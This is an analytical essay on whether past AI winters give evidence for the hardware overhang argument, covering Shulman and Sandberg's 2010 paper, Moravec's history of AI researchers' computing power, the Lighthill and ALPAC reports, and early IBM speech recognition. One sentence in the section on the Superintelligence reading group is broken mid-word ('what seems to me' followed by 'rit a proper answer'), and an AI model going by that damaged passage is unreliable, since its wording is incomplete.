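# AI winters as evidence on the hardware overhang argument

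## The hardware overhang argument and how an AI winter could test it

Progress in artificial intelligence depends on faster, cheaper computers and on better methods for using them. Price-performance, the amount of calculation a fixed sum of money buys, has doubled every few years for most of the period since the 1950s, a trend loosely called Moore's law. Methods have improved less steadily. Research programs have stalled, funders have withdrawn, and whole approaches have gone out of fashion for a decade or more before coming back. Periods of reduced funding for and interest in AI research are called AI winters.

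Some writers on AI safety think it is dangerous for AI methods to stall while computers keep improving. Unused compute (the amount of calculation available to an AI system or project) then piles up, and whoever makes the next advance in software can use all of it at once. This unused compute is called a hardware overhang. The idea matters for policy because opponents of a pause in AI development often argue that a pause would build up an overhang and end in a sudden leap. AI's history is a rough test of this argument, because the field has stalled several times while computers kept getting cheaper.

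### Early and gradual, or late and abrupt

Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Anders Sandberg of Oxford presented the argument at a conference on computing and philosophy in Munich in October 2010. Their paper, *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), starts from a forecast that Hans Moravec, Ray Solomonoff and Vernor Vinge had each made in some version. In this forecast, processing power greater than the human brain's will be cheap within several decades, and someone will probably write the software for human-level AI within another two decades, so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060.

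Critics usually attack the step from hardware to software, because having a powerful computer does not tell anyone what program to run on it. Shulman and Sandberg devoted much of their talk to the evidence for that step. Sandberg's blog post the next day, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), reported that they had found the link between hardware and AI performance weak in many domains, though not absent. Faster machines had brought large improvements in chess, text processing and computer vision. They had also let researchers evolve new algorithms and use bigger datasets, and the growth of computing had drawn more clever people into the field. But better software often produced bigger jumps. Since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had improved far less.

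That last comparison is loose because intelligence has no agreed unit, so nobody can say what a billionfold improvement in it would look like. A billionfold increase in compute is also only about thirty doublings, and if each doubling improves performance by the same modest amount, we should expect only thirty modest improvements. Sandberg was also writing two years before the neural-network results of 2012, after which developers got large gains by training bigger networks on more compute. The evidence is decent support for the claim that hardware mattered little in some domains up to 2010, but it doesn't establish that hardware matters little in general.

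Sandberg's explanation for the weak link was that AI waits on inventions that people can't make in parallel. Ten thousand researchers working for one year probably can't match one thousand working for ten, because each experiment takes time to design and run, and the next one depends on its result. Under such a bottleneck progress should be slow, intermittent and hard to predict. From there the argument runs as follows:

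1. The effective intelligence of an AI program grows with the hardware it runs on. More hardware gives a faster program, a more powerful one, or more copies.
2. If hardware is the bottleneck, someone builds the first human-level AI about as soon as the largest machines can carry it. Sandberg imagined the future counterpart of Google's servers or the Sequoia supercomputer. Such a project is already spending all it can afford, so it has little compute to spare for further copies, and growth has to wait for more hardware.
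3. If software is the bottleneck, hardware passes the level needed and keeps improving. When the missing insight finally comes, the developer can run many copies, or very fast ones, immediately.
4. So AI that arrives early should have a gradual takeoff (the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it), at first no faster than Moore's law. AI that arrives late should have an abrupt one.

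"Late" here means late relative to the hardware. If price-performance doubles every $T$ years, and the software arrives $d$ years after a project could first afford the hardware for one system, then the same budget can by then run $2^{d/T}$ systems. With a doubling time of two years and a delay of twenty years, that is $2^{10}$, or about a thousand systems.

Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently that AI would come late and smoothly. Most societies would be unprepared for a sharp takeoff, which would leave little time to make the systems docile and would reward whoever compromised on safety to get there first. Anyone who accepts these claims has some reason to prefer that AI come sooner, and people have since made a policy argument from this.

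### Run-time overhang and training overhang

The word "overhang" now covers several quantities, and two of them need keeping apart because they call for different evidence.

Shulman and Sandberg meant a run-time overhang, in which enough hardware already exists to run many or very fast copies of an advanced AI as soon as the first one works. The research group AI Impacts uses the term in the same way. Its *Hardware overhang* (2018) contrasts this with the case where software for powerful AI comes before the hardware is cheap, so the first such systems are expensive and stay rare. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, similarly describe a "computing overhang" in which AIs spread across the existing hardware, soon outnumber people, and might think thousands or millions of times faster than humans.

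Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) puts the idea into a formula, in which the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort applied to improving it divided by "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists hardware as a source of possibly low recalcitrance, because a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more machines. The same group's *Superintelligence 27* adds that faster hardware progress means a larger overhang and a faster takeoff, which leaves less time to respond and improves the chances of small projects, which are less likely to be careful.

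One participant in the reading group raised what seems to me​

rit a proper answer: why would all that hardware be sitting idle? If it is cheap, and can stand in for good software to some extent, developers should already have bought a lot of it on the way to human level. A run-time overhang of the dramatic sort needs hardware that is nearly useless to the second-best program and very useful to the best.

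A training overhang is the gap between the compute used to train current systems and the compute developers could quickly use. (Training is the stage in which a program's internal settings are fitted to data.) Zach Stein-Perlman uses this definition in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) and proposes measuring the gap in orders of magnitude. If the largest training run so far took $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations and a laboratory could quickly do one with $10^{28}$, the overhang is two orders of magnitude.

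People still use the term "compute overhang" inconsistently. In *Taboo “compute overhang”* (2023), Stein-Perlman reports asking friends what it meant and getting different answers. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. Stein-Perlman considers this definition useless because very little hardware would be enough with good enough methods. He recommends defining the term at every use, and suggests the training sense as the best candidate for a standard definition. A reader replied with seven more uses, including the chance that a small laboratory far from the frontier makes a breakthrough, and the difference between the compute needed to build a system and the compute needed to run it.

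That difference is now a problem for the 2010 argument. A reader of *Cruxes for overhang* guessed that OpenAI trained its language model GPT-4 on about 10,000 graphics chips and that running it takes about eight. If so, the training hardware could run about 1,250 copies as soon as training ended. Sandberg's picture of an early AI with no compute to spare fails for systems of this kind, because even a system trained with all the compute its developer can afford creates a run-time overhang.

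An AI winter can test a claim about training overhang, that a field that has fallen behind its hardware advances rapidly when work resumes. It can't show what happens when someone copies a human-level system across the world's spare machines, because no winter ended with such a system. "Training" has to be read loosely for the older cases, since many programs of the 1960s and 1970s learned nothing from data. For those programs, the relevant compute is what researchers could use to build, test and run them.

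Evidence for a run-time overhang can count against a training overhang. If extra hardware barely improved AI programs before 2010, software was probably the bottleneck, and a large stock of hardware may be available to run the first human-level program. But in that case, idle hardware should also have helped little when research resumed after a winter, unless researchers came back with methods that used it better.

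### Which downturns count

Historians disagree about which periods deserve the name of AI winter. The conventional account, which Techopedia repeats, dates the first one from 1974 to 1980 and describes a shortage of funding. The historian Thomas Haigh rejects this account in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), arguing that the AI community grew steadily through the 1970s. According to Haigh's lecture slides, membership of SIGART, the AI group within the computing society ACM, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. The Lighthill Report, the British review usually blamed for the decline, also came out in 1973. In a later column in the same publication, Haigh reserves the name for a two-decade slump that began when a government-funded bubble in expert systems (programs built on specialists' rules) burst.

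Membership isn't money, and a near-tripling of members is compatible with deep cuts to particular laboratories and topics. For present purposes the quarrel matters less than it might, because unused compute would pile up behind a particular line of research, whatever the health of the field as a whole. The cases worth examining are lines of work that lost money or followers:

- machine translation and speech recognition, after the funding cuts of the 1960s and 1970s
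- neural networks, which learn by adjusting the connections between simple units, from the critical book *Perceptrons* in 1969 to 1989
- neural networks again, from the slump of the 1990s to the results of 2012
- expert systems, and the specialized Lisp machines sold to AI programmers, after 1987

Computer chess makes a useful comparison, since its programmers kept their access to fast computers.

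### What the argument predicts

If the overhang argument is right, algorithmic progress should slow during an AI winter while usable compute still rises, and results should jump once work resumes because of the compute that has accumulated. Any of these predictions could fail while the others hold.

Algorithmic progress means improvement in methods that gives better results from the same compute. If important methods appeared during an AI winter at about the usual rate, that would be evidence against a slowdown in algorithmic progress. The serial bottleneck in Shulman and Sandberg's argument gives some reason to expect this. If ten thousand researchers can't do in one year what a thousand can do in ten, then a funding cut that removes nine tenths of a field's researchers should reduce its progress by much less than nine tenths.

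Falling computer prices don't show that AI researchers could use more compute. A laboratory that has lost its grant may keep the same machine for a decade, and a program written for one kind of computer may gain nothing from another kind. If the researchers who returned to a problem after a winter could use hardly more compute than those who had left it, no hardware overhang had built up.

The predicted jump is harder to check because the argument also makes a claim about its cause. Stein-Perlman sets out two simplified models. In the first, developers who resume work catch up with the level they would have reached without a pause. In the second, progress resumes at its old rate, so everything is delayed by the length of the pause. Stein-Perlman expects the outcome to fall between the two, but closer to the second than compute alone would suggest, because developers learn by doing. For example,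 a laboratory does better at a training run of $10^{28}$ operations if it managed one of $10^{27}$ the year before. Progress at the old rate after a winter would therefore count against the argument.

A jump in AI performance after a winter could have causes other than hardware that accumulated in the meantime. The cleanest check is to run the revived program on a computer like those researchers had before the winter. If it still performs well, the new method explains the jump, but if its advantage disappears, the newer hardware was necessary. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives modern evidence for both possibilities. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 performed strongly after a final training run of 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used 30.8 million on more powerful chips. Epoch AI attributes this to better methods. But it also finds support for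 the idea that some algorithmic advances show their benefits only at large scale. If researchers discovered such a method during a winter, it could look like a failure for years.

Increased spending can also look like an overhang. A revived field may have far more compute because its sponsors are spending ten times as much, not because hardware got cheaper during the winter. The fair measure of the overhang is how much compute the old budget would buy at the new prices.

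### Measuring a jump in years

"Jump" needs a definition that works for translation scores and chess ratings alike. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a discontinuity in years of progress at the earlier rate. Take the distance between the new result and the old trend, and divide it by the trend's yearly gain. If the last result was $y_0$ in year $t_0$, the trend gained $r$ per year, and the new result is $y_1$ in year $t_1$, then the discontinuity is

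$$D = \frac{y_1 - \left[y_0 + r(t_1 - t_0)\right]}{r}$$

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large.

Suppose a speech recognizer's score on a fixed test rises by 2 points a year and stands at 40 when its funding stops. Nobody works on it for ten years. Work then resumes, and two years later the team reports a score of 90. The old trend, extended over all twelve years, would have reached 64. The new score is 26 points higher, which is a discontinuity of 13 years at the old rate of 2 points a year.

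Now suppose the score is 64. The discontinuity is zero, although the team has gained 24 points in two years of work, six times the old pace. This is a real trap, since a field that rushes back to its old trend and stops there is just what many people mean by an overhang, and the formula registers nothing. A test of the argument has to record the pace after work resumes as well as the distance above trend. (Had progress merely restarted at the old rate, the score would be 44, ten years behind.)

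The answer also depends on the curve one fits to the earlier data. AI Impacts estimates that the steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. Records from the early decades of AI are sparse, so small discontinuities in them are unreliable. A large discontinuity is not enough to show an overhang either. AI Impacts examined 38 technological trends, chosen because they looked likely to contain discontinuities, and found large and clear ones in 12. Many of those had nothing to do with a pause.

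### External and internal pauses

The reason for a halt affects what one can learn from it. An external pause is caused by something outside the technology, such as a war, a law or a funder's decision, while an internal pause is caused by the technology's own technical difficulties. Jeffrey Heninger draws this distinction in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), a survey that excludes internal pauses and found no good examples of overhang. A government that halts AI development imposes an external pause. When engineers get stuck and then find a new design, the burst of progress that follows may come entirely from the design, so it is poor evidence about what happens when a government lifts a ban.

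Heninger's rule suits the policy question, but Shulman and Sandberg's 2010 argument concerns a pause that arises within the field, when the software is too hard to write and hardware keeps improving. A winter is therefore relevant to their argument if it came from technical failure, and to the case against a policy pause if it came from a funder's change of mind.

Most winters are hard to attribute to either lost funding or a technical obstacle alone, because funders tend to withdraw when results disappoint. If groups that kept their funding, or worked in countries without cuts, got no further than the groups that lost it, the obstacle was probably technical. Another test is to run the pre-winter method on the later hardware. If it performs much better with no new ideas, researchers could have had those gains as computers improved, and the lost funding is a likely reason that they didn't.

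## The computing power of AI researchers, 1960 to 2000

A hardware overhang can build up during an AI winter only if computers get cheaper and AI projects don't use the extra computing power this makes available. Nobody disputes that computers got cheaper, but the machines AI researchers had are less well known. The fullest account comes from Hans Moravec, who worked on robot vision from the early 1970s and later joined Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec (1998) estimates in *When will computer hardware match the human brain* that general computing power grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to an AI program stayed close to 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second).

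### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

In the 1950s the few AI centers had the largest computers of the day, such as the IBM 704, which ran at a good fraction of a MIPS. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the US government kept funding AI in case it suddenly worked, but paid only for medium-sized machines. Money got tighter around 1970, and for almost all of the 1970s researchers made do with the Digital Equipment Corporation's PDP-10, which ran at just under 1 MIPS. Digital gave the Stanford AI laboratory a 1.5 MIPS model late in the decade. In the 1980s research groups bought Digital's Vax, and then workstations for individual researchers such as the Sun-3, which were far cheaper and hardly any faster.

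Moravec's *Power and Presence* (1998), a chapter from a book on robots, puts round prices on most of these steps.

| Period | Typical AI machine | Price in dollars | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | Large mainframe | 10,000,000 | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | 1,000,000 | Just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | Vax | 100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Late 1980s | Sun-3 workstation | 10,000 | About 1 MIPS |
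| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | 1,000 | 1 MIPS |

Between the mid-1960s and the late 1980s, the money spent on one machine fell by a factor of a thousand, from 10 million dollars to 10,000. Computing power per dollar rose by about the same factor, from roughly 1 MIPS per 10 million dollars to 1 MIPS per 10,000 dollars. One machine therefore had about 1 MIPS of computing power at both dates.

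This is close to circular, because if every machine in the table runs at 1 MIPS, the price of a MIPS has to fall exactly as fast as the price of the machine. The trend Moravec fitted to 150 computers gives a fairer check. Power per dollar doubled every two years until 1980 and every 18 months in the 1980s, which makes about 13 doublings from 1965 to 1988, or a roughly 7,000-fold gain. Since spending fell a thousandfold, AI researchers should have ended up with about seven times as much computing power. (Moravec's journal article prices the 1960s machines at only a few million dollars, which makes the fall in spending smaller and the expected gain larger.) So falling spending probably didn't cancel the gain in power per dollar as exactly as the table suggests, but even a sevenfold or twentyfold gain in over two decades is a stall compared with the gain of thousands of times elsewhere in computing.

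An overhang did build up, measured by what the old budget would buy at the new prices. A project that still had 10 million dollars for one machine in the late 1980s could have bought around 1,000 MIPS. Supercomputers reached about that speed, a billion calculations a second, by 1990. For a single project, the overhang was three orders of magnitude. But it consisted of computers that AI laboratories could not afford, and cheaper hardware alone would never have given them access to it.

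Some of the restraint also came from a belief that faster computers weren't needed. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that the field lacked only the theory. Moravec's work on stereo vision had convinced him of the opposite, because the PDP-10 was hopelessly slow even for that. In 1974 he guessed that a project on the scale of the Apollo program could wire together a million of the new single-chip computers in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. In his 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he concluded that the electronics of the day could already provide more power than AI was getting. So at least one researcher saw a hardware overhang at the time and wanted to use it.

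### Why the money fell

Before the 1970s, AI in the United States depended heavily on the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), according to Thomas Haigh's article in Communications of the ACM. ARPA's AI budget reportedly exceeded those of all other funders worldwide combined. MIT and Stanford received most of the money, and the agency asked for neither competitive review nor specific results. Haigh writes that Congress, worried during the Vietnam War that the military had too much influence over universities, ended this arrangement by barring ARPA from funding work with no direct military use.

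Haigh dates that law to 1973. The better-known restriction, the Mansfield Amendment, is older. KubeDojo's *The Cold War Blank Check* identifies it as section 203 of a 1969 statute, and Science for the People's *Resurgent Militarism in Academia* gives its test, a "direct and apparent" relationship to military interests. The earlier date fits the funding record better, because ARPA began to cut AI funding at the start of the 1970s, according to the history magazine Technology's Stories. The same account attributes the cuts to disappointment that researchers had not produced the thinking machines they had promised. The American cuts therefore combine an external pause with an internal one, and the dates don't separate the two.

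Britain's case looks more like a funder's decision. The Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI. He spent two months reading and talking to people in the field, and the Council published his survey with several replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill divided AI into advanced automation, computer models of the brain and of psychology, and a middle category he called "building robots", which covered general-purpose work on problem solving, vision and language. He thought automation and brain modeling had made respectable if disappointing progress, but the middle category was failing and gave the field no real unity.

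Lighthill blamed much of the disappointment with AI on the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in possible combinations as a problem gets larger. In theorem proving, he wrote, it rapidly cancelled any advantage from more computer power. If a program has ten choices at each step, looking $d$ steps ahead means examining $10^d$ sequences, so a computer a thousand times faster lets it look only three steps further. If most of AI had been like that, the overhang of the late 1980s would have let programs search only three more steps ahead.

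Yet in other parts of the same survey, the obstacle is computing power. Lighthill complained about how much computer time programs needed to tell everyday objects apart. He also admired a program by Terry Winograd of MIT that could converse about blocks on a table, but noted that a large computer could only just sustain the conversation, and slowly. A hundredfold more compute would have helped with both. His advice to build in detailed human knowledge of each problem made sense for researchers limited to the machines of 1972, but it is weaker evidence of what faster machines could have done.

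Historians doubt that Lighthill's survey was as independent as it looked. Agar (2020), in *What is science for*, shows that the Council gave Lighthill early guidance, and traces his criticisms to his lifelong belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. Haigh says the Council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the most important AI laboratory in the country.

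The dispute was partly about computers, because Edinburgh wanted a PDP-10. Michie's reply in the Lighthill volume praised the machine's design but gave more weight to the growing stock of AI programs that American laboratories had written for it, which ran on none of the machines the British had. A faster British computer without that software would have left Edinburgh nearly as badly off. A revived field may therefore be unable to use idle computing power at once, because in a winter laboratories also lose the software that makes the hardware useful.

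British academics lost confidence in AI for almost a decade, until a review in 1982 led to new government funding. This loss of confidence probably had little effect on progress worldwide. Michie estimated that the American effort was at least twenty times the British one, so even a complete halt in Britain would have removed less than five percent of the two countries' combined work.

### More people on the same machines

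Haigh's argument that there was no first AI winter rests mainly on headcount, especially SIGART's membership, which nearly tripled between 1973 and 1978 after doubling in the previous four years. ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, so AI's share of computer scientists' interest was rising during what people now call its darkest years. Haigh argues that the period is remembered as a winter because the cuts fell hardest on a few elite laboratories, whose members gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs.

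This is compatible with the stall Moravec describes, and helps explain it. In his account, the number of AI computers rose greatly as the price of each one fell, which absorbed the gains in efficiency. As a rough test using the membership figures, suppose AI's total spending on computers stayed flat from 1973 to 1978. With price-performance doubling every two years, the same money would have bought $2^{5/2}$, or about 5.7, times as much compute in 1978. Membership grew 2.8-fold, so compute per member should have doubled, but Moravec reports almost no rise. Membership growth would then account for somewhat more than half of the lost gain, measured in doublings, and smaller budgets or aging machines for the rest.

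This calculation depends on the assumption that SIGART members stand for AI researchers. Many members worked in other fields and were just curious about AI, and some surely had no AI program to run. Still, the count would have to be far off for nobody to have been working on AI software in the 1970s. The number of programmers grew during the decade while each had about as much compute as before, whereas the overhang argument assumes that software stalls while hardware improves quickly. Programmers in that position have good reason to look for methods that run well on small machines, and little chance of finding the ones that need big machines.

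### Landmark systems kept pace

One dataset seems to contradict all this. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimates the compute used to train well-known learning systems from 1952 on. Before 2010, that compute doubled about every 21.3 months, with a 95 percent interval of 17 to 29 months (the paper's abstract rounds the estimate to 20, and its conclusion to 18). Doubling every 21.3 months multiplies compute by about 120,000 from 1960 to 1990. Moravec gives almost exactly the same growth for computing in general, and says AI was cut off from it.

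Part of the answer is that Moravec's MIPS measure speed, while Sevilla and colleagues count the total operations in a training run, which is speed multiplied by time. Their trend line starts at about $3 \times 10^4$ operations in 1952. Following it forward gives about $7 \times 10^5$ operations in 1960 and $8 \times 10^{10}$ in 1990. At 1 MIPS, counting one instruction per operation, the 1960 run takes less than a second and the 1990 run takes about a day. If each arithmetic operation needs ten instructions, they take seven seconds and nine or ten days. So the landmark systems could have followed their whole trend up to 1990 on computers that never got faster, just by running longer. Cheap workstations made such long runs practical. A researcher sharing a PDP-10 with a whole laboratory could hardly take it over for a week, but someone with a Sun-3 could leave it running.

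The two accounts also cover different programs. The dataset includes only systems that learned from data, advanced the state of the art and were notable, for instance because they had more than a thousand citations. Moravec was describing ordinary programs in ordinary laboratories, and before the 1990s these usually did not learn. Systems that became famous may well have used more compute than most.

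The dataset has only 19 systems for the 58 years before 2010, about one every three years, and only ten of them set a new record for compute. It comes with a warning that it is biased and probably contains mistakes. A straight line fitted to so few points could hide a ten-year stall. The interval on the doubling time alone allows for anything from a five-thousandfold to a two-millionfold increase in compute between 1960 and 1990.

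The stall in computing power cannot have affected all AI research equally. The few projects that could wait for an answer could use much more compute per run by running for longer. Longer runs did not help programs that had to keep up with the world, such as a robot's vision system, because they were limited by the machine's speed. An overhang could therefore build up in one kind of AI while another kind used its hardware fully.

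### The thaw after 1990

By 1990 the price of an AI researcher's computer had stopped falling, so its computing power began to rise with price-performance. Moravec puts the power available to individual AI and robotics programs at 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998, roughly a doubling every year. *AI's Sudden Boil*, a later version of his chart, reaches 1,000 MIPS in 2000.

He credits this growth with a sudden run of successes. Programs read printed text, recognized speech and translated, and robots drove across the country and crawled on Mars. His most detailed example is character reading. Good programs for it appeared at the end of the 1980s, when common computers reached 10 MIPS, and relied on hand-built feature detectors. Programs that could learn an unusual typeface from examples appeared once computers passed 100 MIPS. More compute changed which methods were worth using, as well as how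 fast they ran.

Moravec's most striking case comes from mathematics. In 1996 EQP, a program at Argonne National Laboratory, proved a conjecture in algebra by Herbert Robbins that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50 MIPS computer. On the 1 MIPS machine of a few years earlier it would have taken nearly five years, and no one would have attempted it. On a 1,000 MIPS supercomputer of 1990 it would have taken less than two days, if the program had suited the machine. Hardware fast enough for the proof therefore existed well before the proof did. Moravec doesn't discuss when someone could have written EQP, so we can't tell whether the proof was delayed because that hardware wasn't used for it or because the method wasn't ready.

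AI researchers' computers improved in the 1990s at about the same rate as computers on the market, which doesn't fit the idea that an overhang was being released. If researchers had drawn on the computing power that had accumulated since the 1960s, their machines should have become hundreds of times as powerful within a year or two. Instead, the overhang grew. In 1990 a supercomputer was about a thousand times as powerful as a typical AI machine. In 1998 the biggest experimental supercomputers could do a few million MIPS, several thousand times the 500 MIPS that Moravec gives for AI. Moravec expected no one to use them for AI, because they cost tens of millions of dollars and physicists needed them. Computer chess, for which manufacturers lent their fastest machines, was the main visible exception.

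### Did compute set the pace?

Moravec's claim that compute held AI back rests largely on timing: computer power was flat while progress was poor, and then both picked up. The economist Robin Hanson attacked this argument in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (March 1998), asking whose computer was supposed to matter. If it was the median researcher's, funders could speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few people and firing the rest. If it was the most powerful computer any AI researcher had, Moravec had to show that this maximum had stalled too. But Hanson recalled AI groups using the Connection Machine, a large parallel computer, before 1990.

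Moravec answered the second half from experience. A few AI laboratories had received Connection Machines with 4,096 small processors. In 1992, on a sabbatical at the manufacturer, he tried half a dozen ways of fitting his robot's mapping program onto one. Communication between the processors was so slow that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, equal to two of the 20 MIPS workstations on his desk. Other users had the same trouble, and the machines in AI laboratories stood mostly unused. He added that all the money AI had ever had for computers would not have bought a serious supercomputer, which is hard to reconcile with his own price list. The Connection Machine story is stronger evidence because it shows that AI laboratories had idle hardware that the software of the day could not exploit.

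Moravec conceded that giving the equipment from 99 percent of AI sites to the remaining one percent would put those sites about seven years ahead, but he thought the political outcry would cost the field 90 percent of its funding. Hanson replied that, by Moravec's logic, even this would be worth doing, because a tenth of the money shared among a hundredth of the researchers would give each ten times as much.

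Hanson's other objection was that progress had followed computer speed in chess, vision, speech and handwriting, subjects many AI researchers had avoided because they looked limited by compute. These researchers chose problems they thought were limited by knowledge, meaning the number of facts available to a program, and there was no particular reason to expect faster machines to help with those. Włodzisław Duch, a Polish researcher who joined the discussion in April, cited Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had promised enormous speed at logical inference and produced little. Moravec thought the leading figures had been wrong about where the difficulty lay. He argued that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both vast computing power and vast knowledge. Hanson asked whether faster hardware would speed up the gathering of that knowledge. Moravec did not answer directly, saying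 only that he thought compute was the pacing factor under current conditions.

Later systems that learn from huge bodies of text can use more compute to take in more knowledge, which blurs the distinction between the two. This supports Moravec's claim in the long run, but not for the 1970s and 1980s, when researchers typed the knowledge in by hand.

Moravec then built a small model to make his intuition explicit. He assumed that a researcher costs 100,000 dollars a year, and that a workstation with its support costs the same. The workstation has 100 MIPS in year 1, the cost of compute halves every year, and human-level AI needs $10^8$ MIPS. The equipment budget is fixed, so if there are fewer researchers, each gets a bigger computer.

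| Researchers | Yearly computer budget for each, in dollars | Hardware sufficient in |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100,000 | Year 20 |
| 500 | 200,000 | Year 19 |
| 125 | 800,000 | Year 17 |
| 10 | 10,000,000 | Year 14 |

With $n$ researchers, the date is about year $20 - \log_2(1000/n)$. Firing half the staff brings the date forward by one year, and firing 99 percent brings it forward by six or seven. Every row holds only if the smaller team still makes all the necessary discoveries in time, and Moravec did not believe that ten people could.

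Hanson called this the start of a model. It lacked what economists call a production function, which here would be a rule for how many successful trials a given number of researchers with given computers achieve in a year. He observed that if adding researchers brought no diminishing returns, the best plan would be to stop research now and hire millions of researchers once the hardware became cheap enough.

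In its pure form, the overhang argument assumes that people can replace time. Moravec's baseline is a thousand people working for twenty years, or 20,000 person-years, which a million people could supply in about a week. If the assumption holds, a pause of nearly twenty years delays human-level AI by only a week and squeezes two decades of progress into that week, on hardware that is already cheap and plentiful. The pause then makes AI development far more dangerous, for a delay too short to be of any use. Any realistic version of the argument has to weaken the assumption about staff, and the more it is weakened, the smaller the jump and the longer the delay.

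Moravec's doubt came from seeing AI research as a repetition of natural evolution, with much trial and error. Contributions depend on luck, he wrote, and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets. He meant this as an argument against the team of ten, but taken alone it favors hiring a million people, who would hold many more tickets. It counts against Hanson's plan only if the draws have to happen in order. Moravec's picture of evolution suggests that they do, because he describes a path of small steps, each useful in itself and each starting from the last. Shulman and Sandberg's serial bottleneck has the same consequence. A million new recruits can't get through twenty years of such steps in a week, and a field that has stopped for twenty years has to make up most of the missing steps at roughly the ordinary pace.

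## Machine translation and speech recognition after the funding cuts of the 1960s and 1970s

Machine translation in the United States lost most of its government funding after 1966 and regained it around 1991, when the same money bought thousands of times as much compute. After a gap that long, any jump in performance should be easy to see. Funding for speech recognition was also interrupted in those years, but the interruption was shorter and less uniform. This section covers both fields because John Pierce, a research director at Bell Telephone Laboratories, attacked both, and because a group at IBM later revived machine translation with mathematics it had developed for speech recognition.

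### Pierce's case against both fields

By 1964 the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had paid for about a decade of research on machine translation. They asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and it formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by Pierce.

ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) is largely an argument about cost. The committee found no shortage of translators. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government agency, had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The committee defined machine translation as useful output without human editing, and concluded that nobody had achieved it for general scientific text. When Georgetown University's project tried to produce usable translations in 1962, after eight years of work, it still needed human editors, which made the process slower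 and more expensive than ordinary translation. In tests on physics papers, readers of raw machine output were 21 percent slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. The Air Force was paying $36 per 1,000 Russian words for edited machine translation, while outside contractors charged $33 for human translation.

The committee thought the field lacked knowledge. Victor Yngve, who worked on translation at MIT, told Pierce that fully automatic translation needed basic knowledge nobody had yet. If such translation proved possible at all, he expected rapid advances in computers to make it economical. Yngve thus stated the premise of the hardware overhang argument in the 1960s. Pierce separately recommended $2.5 to $3 million a year for computational linguistics. He argued that small experiments had misled people, and that the real problems appear only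 above a certain size of grammar, dictionary and corpus (a body of text for study).

Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, says the ALPAC report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for some twenty years. The report's best-known figure, $20 million in past spending, included computer equipment and loosely related work, and Hutchins thinks translation research itself received nearer $12 or $13 million. American projects ended at different times. Georgetown's funding had stopped after 1963 and Harvard's project had ended in 1964, while Wayne State University continued until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975. Still, Nelson (1967), reporting on the committee's findings in *Science*, found only a small number of American institutions with translation projects. Research continued in Europe and Japan.

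Pierce turned to speech in a 1969 letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. Furui (2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, an essay that borrows the letter's title, summarizes the argument. People actually hear very little of what a speaker says and fill in the rest from memory. On a noisy train, a native English speaker can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner can't. So a machine that recognizes speech in general would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. Pierce also called the research a deception and a waste of money that had produced no solid knowledge. (Programs of the time could recognize about a hundred words in real time on a PDP-10, with 95 percent accuracy.)

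Bell Labs stopped its speech recognition research. According to Furui, the work resumed some years later under a visiting researcher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Elsewhere the letter had less effect. ARPA ran a speech program in the 1970s, which it classed as AI, but the program ended within the decade. IBM formed a speech group at about the same time, and it survived because the company paid for it. *Between the Booms*, another of Thomas Haigh's columns in Communications of the ACM, explains that IBM was losing customers to minicomputers and saw speech recognition as a new use for powerful mainframes.

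### How IBM's recognizer chose its words

Fred Jelinek and Lalit Bahl, who led the IBM group's thinking, were information theorists. They accepted Pierce's point that the sounds alone aren't enough to determine what someone said. But they got the missing knowledge by counting words in text, with no attempt at understanding. Their central tool was a hidden Markov model.

1. The program cuts the recording into short slices and describes each slice by its acoustic features.
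2. It represents each word as a chain of states, which correspond to the successive sounds in the word. The states are "hidden" because the program has only the acoustic features to go on. Each state has a probability of passing to the next state and a probability of producing each kind of slice.
3. From these numbers the program calculates $P(a \mid w)$, the probability that a speaker who says the word sequence $w$ would produce the recording $a$.
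4. A second model, the language model, supplies $P(w)$, the probability that anyone would say those words in the first place. A common version looks at how often each word follows the two words before it in a large body of text.
5. The program looks for the sequence with the highest product of the two:

$$\hat{w} = \arg\max_{w} \; P(a \mid w)\,P(w)$$

Nobody can check every possible sequence, so the program builds sentences up word by word and drops the unpromising ones along the way.

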